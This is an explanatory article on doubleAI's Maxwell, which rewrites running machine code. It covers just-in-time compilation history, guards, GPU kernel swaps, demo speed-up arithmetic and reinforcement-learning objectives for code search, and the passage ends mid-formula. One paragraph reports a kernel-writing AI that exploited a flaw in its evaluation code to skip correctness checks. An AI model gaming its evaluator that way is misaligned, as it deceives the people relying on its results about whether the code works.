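# Maxwell, doubleAI's system for rewriting code while it runs

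## What doubleAI announced and what the terms mean

Maxwell is an AI system that speeds up computer programs while they are running. The Tel Aviv company doubleAI announced it on 19 October 2026 and opened it for early access the same day. Constantin reported in *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (2026) that Maxwell monitors a running program and rewrites its machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out, to suit the hardware and the data. It works on ordinary processors (CPUs) and on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. It does not change the source code, the text that programmers write and read.

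doubleAI calls Maxwell the first "code execution model", its own term for an AI that improves a program as it runs instead of writing source code for people. On the product page, doubleAI's *Maxwell*, the company writes that it formally proves every improvement equivalent to the original code. No person reviews the changes, so a customer has to trust the proof where they would normally trust a colleague's reading and a set of tests.

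At launch the company gave two headline speed-ups (the old running time divided by the new one). Data pipelines, the programs that load, clean and combine data, ran more than 38 times faster, and the small routines that do the arithmetic inside AI models ran more than 4.5 times faster. The product page gives the second figure as 4.25.

### From source code to machine code

A processor can run only machine code, which consists of long sequences of very simple instructions such as "fetch the number at this address" or "multiply these two numbers". A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code. Usually a developer compiles a program once and ships the result to customers, who run it on machines the developer has never seen. Python, the language used in both of doubleAI's recorded demonstrations, mostly relies on an interpreter instead. The interpreter, itself a compiled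 program, goes through the code step by step and works out at each step what type of data it is handling. This is flexible but slow, so Python programs tend to pass heavy arithmetic to libraries compiled in advance.

On a GPU, that heavy arithmetic is done by kernels, small routines that thousands of threads run at once, each on its own slice of the data. They are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. For every word or part of a word that a language model writes, the GPU runs a long series of kernels through the model's layers. One multiplies matrices, another rescales the results, and so on. A handful of kernels can account for most of the running time, so they are the obvious ones to speed up. doubleAI also uses the word for heavily used routines on CPUs.

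The compiler has to work with little information. It has the program's text and a broad family of processors to target. It usually doesn't have the exact chip or the length and values of the lists customers will feed in, so it has to produce code that is correct for all of them.

A shop's program might multiply a million prices by an exchange rate. If the program must run on every ordinary PC, the compiler can use only instructions that even old machines have. On standard 64-bit PC processors, those instructions multiply two such numbers at a time, so the program needs 500,000 multiply instructions. Many server processors have wider instructions that handle eight at a time, which reduces the count to 125,000. The running time falls by less than that because fetching the prices from memory also takes time. If every customer so far has paid in the home currency, the rate has always been 1 and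 the program could skip the multiplications. A system can discover this by monitoring the program as it runs, but not from the source code alone.

Specialisation means making a version of the code that is fast for particular hardware or data. In the shop example, the version without multiplications gives wrong prices as soon as a foreign customer turns up. It therefore needs a guard, which is a quick check that the rate is still 1, and a way to return to the original code when the check fails.

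Research from outside doubleAI offers evidence that fitting code to its data matters. In *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) had a language model write GPU kernels to replace standard ones from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Their benchmark fixes the input size in every task because many optimisations work only for certain sizes. On an Nvidia L40S chip, their kernel for layer normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside a neural network) ran 4.8 times as fast as PyTorch's on one particular array. Their kernel for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices was only 1.3% faster, so the room for improvement varies widely between operations. Some of the gain may also have come from less precise arithmetic, which the benchmark allowed as long as the answers stayed within a set tolerance. A system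 that promises equivalent results has less freedom to reduce precision.

doubleAI's own demonstrations are small enough to follow. In one recording, two copies of the same Python script use Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to make 180 transcriptions on the same consumer graphics card. The plain run takes 106.23 seconds and the run with Maxwell 49.82, a speed-up of 2.1×, and the transcripts are identical. The other recording uses only the CPU. The script calls NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to compute betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a point lies on the shortest routes between other points. Fifteen runs take 61.44 seconds without Maxwell and 17.50 with it, or 3.5×. According to doubleAI, Maxwell first gathers data on the running program and then swaps in the faster versions while the program carries on. The product page leaves open whether Maxwell found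 those versions within the minute or had them ready beforehand, and that makes a large difference to what a new customer could expect on the first day.

Improving code while it runs is an old idea. Just-in-time compilers, which produce or improve machine code while a program is running, have been standard in web browsers and Java for many years, and they too specialise code based on how the program behaves. Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026) noted at the launch that such capabilities had previously belonged to run-time optimisers. However, a just-in-time compiler applies rewriting rules written by its engineers. If doubleAI's description is accurate, Maxwell is new because an AI devises the faster version, which may look nothing like the original, and trust in that version has to rest on a proof rather than on engineers' confidence in their rules.

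### Coding agents and code execution models

Most AI programming tools today work on source code. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, takes a person's request, edits the project's files, runs the tests and presents the result as a list of added and deleted lines. A person can read those lines and reject them. If the person accepts them, the compiler translates them like the rest of the code, and they stay in the project's history, where other programmers can find them later.

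Maxwell rewrites code without anyone requesting a particular change, and it produces no edited file for a programmer to read. Amnon Shashua, doubleAI's chief executive, described execution models to Globes as "hardware agents" and as AI that "works for the machine, rather than for the programmer". In place of a reviewer, a component that the company calls a verifier checks the code. It is an algorithm, separate from the language model, that lets through only code it can prove correct. The separation matters because a language model that checks its own work can easily make the same mistake twice.

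Figures that doubleAI published in March 2026 help explain why it chose this approach. The company had tested leading coding agents on rewriting the kernels in cuGraph, Nvidia's library for analysing networks on GPUs. According to doubleAI, the agents produced faulty code in about 40% of tasks and often got kernels wrong even when they had the library's own tests. This is a company's measurement of its competitors, and the agents have advanced since March. Still, even a tenth of that error rate would rule out putting AI-written machine code into a live program unchecked. Human review is hardly an option either, because very few people can read optimised machine code with any confidence, and a system that keeps adapting to new data would soon produce code faster than they could check it.

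In practice, the two kinds of system overlap more than the slogan suggests, because coding agents can write fast kernels too. doubleAI's May 2026 post, *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell*, compared the company's optimiser with a team of agents from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, that had spent three weeks on the same set of GPU problems. doubleAI's system performed better, but both were doing the same sort of work, and neither was changing a customer's program while it ran.

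### The company behind it

Shashua is a computer science professor best known for co-founding Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In August 2026, Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) cited sources saying he had stepped down as Mobileye's chief executive to concentrate on the new company. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, also a professor, is doubleAI's chief technology officer, according to Schweiger's *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code* (2026). The other co-founders are Yoav Levine, Or Sharir, Noam Wies and Gal Beniamini.

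At the launch, Globes reported that doubleAI had raised $200 million so far and was valued at $1 billion in its latest round. The investors include the venture firms Lightspeed and Bessemer, Dell Technologies Capital, and Nvidia, whose chips and libraries supply many of the baselines that doubleAI measures itself against. In late November, *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* ("We are facing superintelligence"), a Hebrew interview with Shashua (Gilead, 2026), gave the total as $220 million. The two figures may well be compatible, because in March doubleAI described the $200 million as its Series A alone, and Dell's fund had led an earlier seed round. A seed round of about $20 million would explain the difference, though none of these reports gives its size.

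### WarpSpeed becomes Maxwell

Some of the work doubleAI now lists under Maxwell was first published under the name "WarpSpeed". In a press release of 2 March 2026, doubleAI announced WarpSpeed as a system that had rewritten every kernel in cuGraph and made them 3.6 times faster on average. Press reports that week used the same name. The product page now lists this work as "doubleAI's Maxwell: Surpassing Expert-Written Kernels At Scale", with the same library and the same 3.6×. The title of the May post on that page also now begins with "Maxwell" instead of "WarpSpeed". The page gives no reason for the change.

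The March announcement of WarpSpeed and the October announcement of Maxwell describe rather different systems. WarpSpeed rewrote a library in advance, so no code changed while a program was running. doubleAI put the result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and users could install it in place of Nvidia's version without changing their own programs. The checking also differed. The March release describes a method that searches for difficult test inputs and then judges whether the outputs are right. Such testing can be very thorough, but it covers only the inputs tried, whereas an equivalence proof covers every permitted input.

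The cuGraph result is therefore good evidence that doubleAI can find fast kernels. It provides little evidence about whether the company can safely swap code inside a running program or prove each swap correct, the two claims that distinguish Maxwell.

Since the launch, doubleAI has broadened the name "Maxwell" further, and it now seems to cover all of the company's optimisation work, including the run-time system. In November, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) listed kernels, data pipelines and video generation as Maxwell's uses so far, and added all the software that serves a large language model to its users.

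### What doubleAI has disclosed about the model

Outsiders know much more about what Maxwell is supposed to do than about how it is built. The product page omits the number of parameters (the adjustable values that set a model's size), the training data, and the computing power Maxwell uses while it looks for improvements. A customer would need that last figure to work out the net saving. Yair Snir of Dell Technologies Capital told Globes that doubleAI develops its own models, which suggests that Maxwell is more than a layer on top of another laboratory's product. But a company could also say this about a model it built from openly available weights.

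doubleAI may have trained Maxwell with one or more of three methods it has described, though this is only a reasonable guess. In its March release, the company named two methods behind WarpSpeed and linked to a paper on each. "Diligent Learning" searches through ideas efficiently when training examples are scarce, as they are for GPU kernels (doubleAI counts only a few thousand well-optimised public ones). "PAC Reasoning" is the testing method described above. In September the company added a post on ArgMaxRL, a training method for tasks where success is a matter of degree, and filed it under code optimisation. Speed-ups vary in size, so this method would suit Maxwell well.

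The scale of the training is even harder to judge. Ma (2026), a Korean trade reporter, wrote in *GPU 비용 67% 깎는다* ("Cutting GPU costs by 67%") that doubleAI had spent half of the money it raised on 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips. doubleAI raised $220 million in total, so that comes to about $110,000 a chip, which is believable only if the sum includes servers, networking and perhaps running costs. Even if the report is right, it gives only the number of chips the company has, and doubleAI also needs them for searching and testing.

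The product page lists, under the heading "Research behind Maxwell", three posts about producing faster code. They cover GPU kernels, cuGraph and the Python data library pandas. The list has no technical paper on how Maxwell replaces code in a running program or how the verifier constructs its proofs.

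## How code is replaced while a program runs

doubleAI describes the run-time side of Maxwell in only a few sentences, but they match a cycle that other systems have followed for more than thirty years. The system measures where a running program spends its time and records the data and hardware involved. It then chooses a routine and installs a version made for those conditions. On later calls a guard tests whether the conditions still hold, and if they don't, the original code runs instead. Engineers have documented the older systems in detail, so it is possible to work out what Maxwell has to get right at each step, even where doubleAI has said little.

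### Older systems that rewrite running code

Most of the techniques come from Self, an experimental programming language that researchers at Stanford University and Sun Microsystems developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In Self, even adding two numbers was a call whose meaning depended on the type of data, so code compiled in the usual way ran very slowly. The Self group built just-in-time compilers that recorded which types occurred at each call and recompiled the routines that ran most often for those types. Urs Hölzle and David Ungar reported in 1994 that this feedback made a set of large Self programs 1.7 times faster. Several people from the project later built HotSpot, which Sun released in 1999 and which still runs most Java programs on servers.

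Self and HotSpot start from a form of the program that still contains much information about what the programmer meant. Dynamo, which Vasanth Bala, Evelyn Duesterwald and Sanjeev Banerjia of Hewlett-Packard described in 2000, started from finished machine code and needed neither the source code nor help from the compiler. It stepped through the program's instructions and counted how often it reached certain points, mostly the starts of loops. After 50 visits to a point, it recorded the path the program took next, optimised that path and stored the result, which then ran in place of the original instructions. Some programs that a compiler had already optimised ran more than 20% faster under Dynamo.

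Dias, by Baziotis, Kang and Mendis, by contrast works on the text of the program. It aims to speed up notebooks, documents in which an analyst writes and runs code one block (or "cell") at a time. When the analyst runs a cell, Dias looks for slow uses of the data library pandas and replaces them with faster code before the cell executes, leaving the analyst's own text unchanged. One rule replaces the pandas function for splitting a column of strings at a given character with a plain Python loop, which was 3.5 times faster in the example the researchers took from a real notebook.

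### Measuring the program and recording its data

A system can find the busy routines by counting or by sampling. HotSpot counts calls and loop iterations, and in its classic server configuration it fully optimised a routine after about 10,000 of them. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at intervals, perhaps 100 times a second, and notes which routine is running. If 800 of 1,000 samples fall in the same routine, the program spends about 80% of its time there. Sampling slows the program less than counting but can miss short bursts of activity.

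A routine's share of the running time limits how much replacing it can speed up the program. If a routine takes a fraction p of the running time and a new version makes it s times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For a routine that takes 80% of the time, a tenfold improvement makes the program 3.6 times faster. For one that takes 10%, the same improvement makes the program only 1.1 times faster, so finding it may not be worth the effort.

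doubleAI says that Maxwell makes its swaps once it has "enough runtime data". The product page doesn't put a number on "enough", and it gives no figure for how much the monitoring itself slows the program. Dias offers a comparison for the second point, although it has an easier job, because it matches patterns in the text and does not time anything. Baziotis and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1 millisecond on average and never more than 23.

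Besides the time, the system has to record what the routine was working on. Self recorded types, and HotSpot also records which way the program goes at each branch, so that its compiler can leave out branches the program has never taken. According to doubleAI, Maxwell reasons about hardware and data and fits the code to the exact machine. The hardware part is fairly easy, since a program can query the processor for its supported instructions and cache sizes, which rarely change during a run. The data part is harder, and the company doesn't list the properties Maxwell records. They could be as simple as the length of an array or as specific as a value that has been the same every time. More specific properties allow faster code but are more likely to change.

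A guard doesn't protect against a version that is correct for all data but fast only for the data the system happened to see. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu described having an AI agent build a text search engine, with a public benchmark as its target. On searches outside the benchmark, the agent's first engine was more than ten times slower than the best existing ones. It improved a great deal once Luu told the agent that other tests existed. A run-time system therefore needs to keep timing a new version after installing it, and to remove it if the original would now be faster. Globes described Maxwell's instructions as evolving over time, which suggests some continued measurement, but didn't explain how Maxwell would notice that a correct replacement had become slow.

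### Installing the new version

Programs usually reach a routine through its address in memory. To install a new version, a system writes the new machine code to a free area, then either changes the address that callers use or puts a jump to the new code at the start of the old. Later calls go to the new version. Calls already in progress finish in the old one, so the system has to keep the old code until no thread needs it. HotSpot can pause every thread safely at certain places in its compiled code, and it does so when a change would be dangerous while threads are running. Any such system also needs permission to write machine code and then execute it, which affects security.

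Changing the address doesn't help if the program calls the routine only once. A simulation might enter a single loop and stay there for six hours, so a better version installed after one minute would never run. Self and HotSpot handle this with "on-stack replacement". At a chosen point in the loop, the system stops the old version, copies its variables to where the new version stores them, and continues in the new version from the same iteration. This requires an exact map between the two versions, which is manageable when one compiler produced both by known steps. It is much harder if an AI has written a version that uses a different algorithm, because the new code may have no point that corresponds to being halfway through the old loop.

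doubleAI says only that Maxwell swaps code in while the program keeps running. Both launch demonstrations repeat the same task many times, so changing the address between calls would be enough to explain them. They provide no evidence that Maxwell can replace a routine partway through a long call.

Systems that replace running code usually prepare the new version in a separate thread so that the program can keep running the old one. Luu tried this with ripgrep, a file-search tool. One thread compiled machine code for the particular search while the ordinary matcher ran in another, and the search switched to the compiled version when it was ready. A few very simple long searches became two to four times faster, but the gain on a more representative set was about 7%. Short searches generally got slower because the compiler took a thread that the search could have used. Luu calls the write-up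 quick and non-rigorous, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but any system that prepares code on the same machine as the program should show a similar pattern.

### Testing the guard and returning to the original

Constantin reported, citing Maxwell's website, that a faster version may depend on certain conditions and that a guard returns control to the original code if they stop holding. Dias uses the simplest form of this, an if-statement. For the string-splitting rule, the if-statement replaces the analyst's line and runs the fast loop if the object is a pandas Series (a single column of data). Otherwise, it runs the original line. Dias has to check the type during the run because a Python name can refer to a different type of object at any moment, and the code alone rarely shows which type it will be.

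The guard must not change the program's behaviour either. To check a column's type, Dias has to evaluate the expression that produces the column, which could have side effects such as printing a message. Dias therefore evaluates the expression only once, as the original code would, and passes the result to whichever branch runs.

Some rules require a more thorough check. Applying a function to a pandas table row by row is slow. Certain functions can be applied to whole columns instead, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. Whether this is safe depends on the function's code, which may come from another cell or library. Dias therefore runs the cell up to that call, stops, inspects the function and then decides whether to rewrite the rest.

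Guards take time, so their position matters. In the earlier shop example, the specialised version skips a million multiplications as long as the exchange rate is 1. If the whole list uses a single rate, one comparison at the start is enough and takes almost no time. If every price had its own rate, the program would need a million comparisons, which could cancel most of the time saved. HotSpot can sometimes do without the guard. When a Java program has loaded only one version of a method, the compiler assumes that no other exists and records which machine code depends on that assumption. If the program later loads a second version, HotSpot discards that machine code. This check happens only when something changes, so it adds no time to ordinary calls.

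Returning to the original is easy if the guard fails at the start of a routine, because the fast version hasn't done anything yet. It is harder if the guard fails partway through. Suppose the shop's program overwrites each price with its converted value and the guard fails after 600,000 of them. Restarting the original routine would convert those 600,000 prices twice. The system instead has to rebuild the exact state the original would have had at that point and continue from there.

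Engineers call this "deoptimisation". Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar introduced it in Self in 1992, originally so that programmers could debug optimised code as if it had not been optimised. HotSpot relies on it constantly. When a Java program takes a branch that the optimised code left out, HotSpot reconstructs the variables and hands the rest of the call to its interpreter. If this happens too often, HotSpot compiles the routine again with fewer assumptions. When the paths a program ran most often kept changing, Dynamo instead stopped intervening and let the original program run.

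Constantin's account of Maxwell leaves open whether guards are at the start of a routine, in the middle, or both. For code devised by an AI, guards at the start would be safer. They remove the need for a map between two dissimilar versions, and they give the equivalence proof a clear set of conditions to assume. The drawback is that the system has to check every condition the fast version depends on before running it, even those that concern only the last few elements of a long list.

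### Replacing code on a GPU

Kernel launches are convenient points at which to replace code in a GPU program. The CPU sends the GPU a series of launches, each specifying a kernel and the addresses and sizes of its data. Most kernels finish within microseconds or milliseconds. A run-time system can intercept a launch and substitute a different kernel, provided that the new one reads the same inputs and leaves its results where the next kernel will read them. Any old kernel already running finishes undisturbed, so on-stack replacement is unnecessary. Nvidia's software already lets a program load new kernels while it runs.

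A larger gain often comes from replacing several kernels with one. If one kernel multiplies a matrix and the next rescales the result, the first writes a large array to memory and the second reads it back. A combined kernel can keep the numbers on the chip, but the system has to recognise the whole sequence of launches and make sure that nothing else in the program uses the array in between. Many AI programs also record a sequence of launches once and replay it to save CPU time. The system must then change the recording, because there are no individual launches to intercept during replay.

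How long a guard takes depends on where the information it checks is stored. The CPU has each array's dimensions and number type at launch, so it can check them in almost no time. The array's values are in the GPU's own memory. The CPU normally queues launches well ahead of the GPU, so to read a value back it would have to wait for the GPU to catch up. A guard on an array's values could therefore take more time than the specialised kernel saves, unless the GPU does the check itself.

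Other systems already adapt GPU work during a run. Since 2023, PyTorch has had a just-in-time compiler that combines operations into new kernels and attaches guards that check array sizes and types. If a guard fails, PyTorch compiles another version, and after too many failures it returns to the ordinary code. *TQP++* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that runs database queries on GPUs and changes the algorithm for each operation according to the data it encounters at run time.

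### Whether Maxwell is the first of its kind

doubleAI coined the term "code execution model", so being first in that category is not much of an achievement in itself. It is more useful to ask which of Maxwell's abilities are new.

Earlier systems such as Self and Dynamo also replaced code in running programs and fitted it to what they observed. Dias did this for Python data programs before doubleAI, as did the framework presented in *Painless and Efficient Scaling of Pandas Programs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). That framework analyses a pandas program just before it runs and optimises it further during the run. The user changes an import line and adds a line or two of configuration.

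However, people wrote the rules for all these systems, and Dias shows how much this restricts them. Baziotis and colleagues picked 20 notebooks at random from those on Kaggle, a data science site, that relied heavily on pandas. They found something to rewrite in 10 of them, wrote rules for it, and measured the speed-up on the same 10. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.29×, and the highest was 3.6×. Dias would probably do worse on notebooks the researchers had never seen, because its rules would fit less often. An AI that can devise replacements for code no engineer anticipated could help with far more programs, even if the method of installing them is conventional.

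Luu's experiment comes close to this. After Luu typed a few sentences, an AI agent wrote both the search engine and the machinery for switching to compiled code. But the agent did its work beforehand, and only an ordinary compiler was at work during a search.

Maxwell's novelty depends largely on when its AI creates the new code. If Maxwell observes a customer's program, writes a new routine and proves it correct during the same run, none of the systems above does anything comparable. If it selects from versions that doubleAI prepared earlier, its run-time work is close to that of PyTorch's compiler and HotSpot, and the AI's contribution is better code to select from.

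The company's published results make it seem more likely that Maxwell prepares code in advance. It reports its GPU benchmark results after "one day of search", which covers many kernels but is still much longer than a demonstration of under a minute. In November, doubleAI wrote that it had used Maxwell to optimise the serving of one named language model on one type of chip, and had then measured the resulting engine. A section of that post headed "Maxwell adapts dynamically" contrasts the engine with rival results that their developers had tuned for one load at a time. But an engine can adapt to the load by switching between prepared versions, so the section doesn't settle whether the code is prepared in advance. It also seems plausible that Maxwell combines prepared versions for popular libraries such as NetworkX with a slower search for a customer's own code.

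### The two launch demonstrations

The recordings on doubleAI's product page are the most direct public evidence of Maxwell working in a running program. In them, a script using Whisper-small on an RTX 4090 card ran 2.1 times faster with Maxwell, and a NetworkX script ran 3.5 times faster.

Both tasks leave a lot of room for improvement. NetworkX is written mainly in Python, and a version in machine code avoids nearly all of the interpreter's work. NetworkX can also pass such calculations to faster compiled libraries if the user installs them. Whisper-small produces its text one piece at a time through twelve layers, so each transcription launches thousands of short GPU operations. With a model this small, the CPU can take as long to prepare those launches as the GPU takes to do the arithmetic. PyTorch's own compiler also reduces this preparation time. It isn't clear from the product page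 whether the plain script used that compiler. If it didn't, a programmer might have obtained part of the 2.1× speedup by adding one line of code.

doubleAI says the Whisper script ran from a cold start, so its time of 49.82 seconds with Maxwell includes loading the model and whatever time Maxwell spent gathering data. This is a fairer test than timing only the part after the swap.

### Why short programs gain little

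A program that starts slowly and then speeds up has two speeds, and the overall figure mixes them. Let N be the number of runs, k the number that finish at the old speed, t0 the original time for a run and t1 the time after the swap. The total time is then

T = k·t0 + (N − k)·t1 + overhead

where the overhead is any time the program loses to monitoring and swapping.

In the NetworkX demonstration N is 15, and the original takes 61.44/15 = 4.10 seconds a run. With Maxwell the whole program took 17.50 seconds, so at most four runs can have finished at the old speed, since five would have taken 20.48. The product page doesn't give the times of individual runs, so the following figures are only illustrative. They assume that all the original runs took equally long, that the swap happened between two runs, and that there was no overhead.

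| Runs at the old speed (k) | Time for each later run (t1) | Speed-up of the later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 s | 3.5× |
| 1 | 0.96 s | 4.3× |
| 2 | 0.72 s | 5.7× |
| 3 | 0.43 s | 9.4× |
| 4 | 0.10 s | 40× |

If three runs finished at the old speed, they took 12.29 seconds, leaving 5.21 seconds for the other twelve. Those would have averaged 0.43 seconds each, about 9.4 times faster than before. Any overhead would leave less time for the later runs and make their speed-up larger. The demonstration is compatible with a replacement that is 3.5 times faster and with one that is 40 times faster, a large difference for a service that runs for weeks. A list of the 15 individual run times would be enough to narrow the range.

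The first three runs are slow and each later one takes 0.43 seconds, so the speed-up depends heavily on how many runs the program makes. A program that makes only three runs gains nothing. With five runs it finishes 1.6 times faster, with 100 runs 7.5 times, and with 1,000 runs 9.2 times. As the number of runs grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 9.4 times.

Short programs may not save enough time to make up for the overhead. The optimiser saves time overall only if the time saved on the later runs, (N − k)(t0 − t1), is greater than the overhead. In this illustration, each later run saves 3.66 seconds. If monitoring and swapping took 5 seconds in another program with the same run times, that program would need two fast runs to make up the time. If it stopped after one, it would have finished sooner without the optimiser.

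A similar calculation for Whisper is less certain because the model has to load first. If loading is ignored, the plain script takes 106.23/180 = 0.59 seconds per transcription. If Maxwell needed the first 40 transcriptions to gather data, the other 140 would have run about 3.2 times faster, compared with 2.1× for the whole script. Loading time also lowers the overall speedup. If it took 10 seconds in both cases, the transcriptions themselves went from 96.23 seconds to 39.82, or 2.4×.

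Recent versions of Java can shorten the slow phase by saving measurements from a trial run, so that the next start needs less time to find the busy routines. If Maxwell keeps its proven versions between runs, a script that a company starts every few minutes could use the fast code almost from the beginning, after a check that the hardware and the program have not changed. Otherwise, Maxwell would mainly benefit programs that repeat the same work for a long time, such as model servers and large data jobs. A script that finishes in two seconds would probably end before Maxwell had gathered enough data to change anything.

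## How faster versions are found

Even experts can't reliably predict which version of a routine will run fastest on a particular machine, so programmers and AI systems search for it. They propose a version, compile it, check its results, time it, and use what they learned to propose the next one. doubleAI's description of WarpSpeed follows this pattern. In its May post, doubleAI wrote that the system designs, implements, verifies, specialises and tunes kernels.

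The check has to be strict because a model rewarded for speed may find ways to cheat. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI had to revise the speed-ups it had announced for AI-written GPU kernels, because its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code and avoided the correctness check in some cases. Timing also needs care because other programs and changes in the chip's temperature affect the result. A version that seems 2% faster after one run may not be faster.

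### What a search can change in one routine

Suppose a delivery company has a routine that finds the nearest of its 1,000 depots for each of a million customers. The original version calculates all one billion distances, writes them to memory, and reads them back to find the smallest for each customer.

The largest savings often come from a better algorithm. If the routine first sorts the depots into squares on a map, it needs to check only the squares around each customer, and might calculate 20 distances per customer instead of 1,000. A smaller change is to leave out the square root in the distance formula, since the depot with the smallest squared distance is also the nearest. Even this can change the answer, because computers round square roots, so two slightly different squared distances can have the same rounded root. The original would treat those depots as tied and take the first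 on the list, while the new version might take the second.

Merging the two steps also helps because the routine can keep only the nearest depot found so far instead of storing a billion distances, which would take up 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

The layout of data in memory also affects speed. Processors usually fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes. If each depot's record fills a block with its name, address and coordinates, the processor fetches all 64 bytes to use the 16 that hold the coordinates. Storing the coordinates in separate lists cuts the data it has to fetch for all the depots from 64,000 bytes to 16,000, which fits in the fastest cache of most processors.

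The routine can also divide the work by customer, because no customer's result depends on another's. Sixteen processor cores can handle 62,500 customers each, and a GPU can assign a thread to every customer. Dividing the depots instead would also work, but the cores would then have to compare their results for each customer.

Finally, four-byte numbers take half the memory of eight-byte ones, and a processor can handle twice as many at a time. They are less precise, so the routine might choose the wrong depot when two are almost equally near. This can't happen if all coordinates are whole kilometres and no customer is more than 4,000 km from any depot. Every squared distance is then a whole number no larger than 16 million, and the usual four-byte format stores all whole numbers up to about 16.8 million exactly. A guard could check these conditions before the fast version runs.

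These changes affect one another. Map squares reduce the number of calculations, but they make neighbouring threads do different things, and GPUs work best when threads do the same thing at the same time. With only 1,000 depots, calculating every distance might be faster. If each of the five choices had four options, there would be 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. At ten seconds each for compiling, checking and timing, one machine would need almost three hours to try them all. Real kernels have many more options, so a search needs a good way to choose which combinations to try.

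### Many agents and "time travel with experience"

doubleAI has described two features of its search. Many agents work in parallel, which lets the system explore different ideas at once. The company calls the other feature "time travel with experience": when a path fails, an agent returns to an earlier decision and tries something else, but keeps what the failed path taught it.

In the depot example, an agent might choose map squares, spend an hour fitting them to a GPU, and find that the threads keep waiting for each other. It would then go back to the earlier code with a short note about the waiting threads. Without the note, it might make the same choice again, and if it carried on from the failed code, it would have to work around an hour of unhelpful changes.

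Returning to an earlier decision instead of starting over can save much work. Suppose a fast kernel requires six good decisions in a row, and a model makes each one correctly one time in five. If it starts from scratch after every failure, it will succeed about once in 5^6 = 15,625 attempts. If it can recognise each bad decision immediately and retry only that one, it needs about five tries per decision, or 30 in total. Real searches fall between these figures, because a bad decision, such as a poor memory layout, may not be apparent until several steps later.

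The same idea underlies Diligent Learning, one of the methods behind WarpSpeed. In a 2025 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described reasoning as a search that follows one path at a time, checks it with a validator, and backtracks when it fails. The validator's quality therefore affects the speed of the search as well as the safety of the result.

### Why the best attempt matters more than the average

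A company that optimises a kernel installs only the fastest correct version, so a model's average speedup is a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose one model always produces a version 1.2 times as fast as the original, while another produces no improvement in 95% of attempts and a version five times as fast in the other 5%. Both average 1.2×. But if each makes 64 attempts, the first model's best is still 1.2×, while the second has a 96% chance of finding a 5× version.

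Ordinary training doesn't reward this difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score (the "reward") for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. The usual aim is to raise the average reward, which can lead a model to produce safe, modest improvements and eventually stop producing the rare attempts that are much better.

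*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaxRL, a method that addresses this for tasks a model either passes or fails. If q is the chance of success, ordinary training maximises q and MaxRL maximises log q. On a log scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so tasks the model rarely passes have much more influence. Maximising log q is equivalent to improving the chance of at least one success in k attempts for every k at once, with each k weighted by 1/k.

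Code optimisation needs a reward that varies by degree, because a correct version can be slightly or much faster. doubleAI addressed this in "ArgMaxRL: Generalizing MaxRL to Continuous Rewards", published on 1 September 2026. In mathematics, "arg max" means the input that gives the highest value, which here would be the version of the code with the greatest speed-up. The objective thus extends log q to continuous rewards, but this can be done in more than one way.

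Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MaxRL, published one form the same month in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TailRL, turns a reward between 0 and 1 into a series of pass-or-fail tests. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt scores more than t. The two objectives are then

average reward = ∫ p(t) dt

TailRL = ∫ log p(t) dt

with t running from 0 to 1 in both. The logarithm gives most weight to the scores that the model rarely reaches.

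At each level of reward, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts in a group that exceed that level. If one attempt scores higher than all the others, it gets all the credit for the levels that only it exceeds. TailRL then subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's credit, so that attempts with above-average credit become more likely and the others less likely.

In the made-up example below, four of the eight attempts give wrong results and score 0, three copy the original code and score 0.4, and one is much faster and scores 1. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training encourages or discourages an attempt.

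| Attempt | Number | Reward | Average-reward training | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 4 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.125 |
| Copy of the original | 3 | 0.4 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Much faster version | 1 | 1 | +0.725 | +0.575 |

Training on the average encourages the model to copy the original, because a copy scores better than the group's average of 0.275. TailRL slightly discourages copying, because the three copies share the credit for the lower levels with the faster version. If the group contained no faster version, both methods would encourage copying, so TailRL still depends on the model occasionally finding one.

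Ramasubramanian and colleagues observed this problem in a code optimisation experiment. GRPO and RLOO, two widely used methods that train on average reward, produced models that copied the input. The model trained with TailRL achieved a speed-up of 7.7× with the best of 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence for training on more than average reward, though a company would need to compile and test a very large number of versions to get the full benefit. It is weaker evidence for ArgMaxRL, which may weight the attempts differently.

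Any method of this kind also needs a reward scale. Speed-ups have no fixed upper limit, so the developers must decide how much better 4× is than 2×. Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that giving some reward levels more weight than others is equivalent to changing the scale. The scale therefore affects how much of the model's search goes toward rare, very fast versions.

### MaxCode improves the search without retraining the model

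ArgMaxRL is a training method. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) also aims for the best result, but it leaves the language model that writes the code unchanged and gives it better information during the search. After each attempt, the system runs the code on test cases and measures its speed. A separate language model then writes a critique that explains errors or bottlenecks and suggests improvements. The code-writing model receives this critique, the measurements and the best speed-up so far.

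The last item matters because it changes which risks are worth taking. MaxCode defines the value of a position in the search as

V(s, u) = E[max(u, G)]

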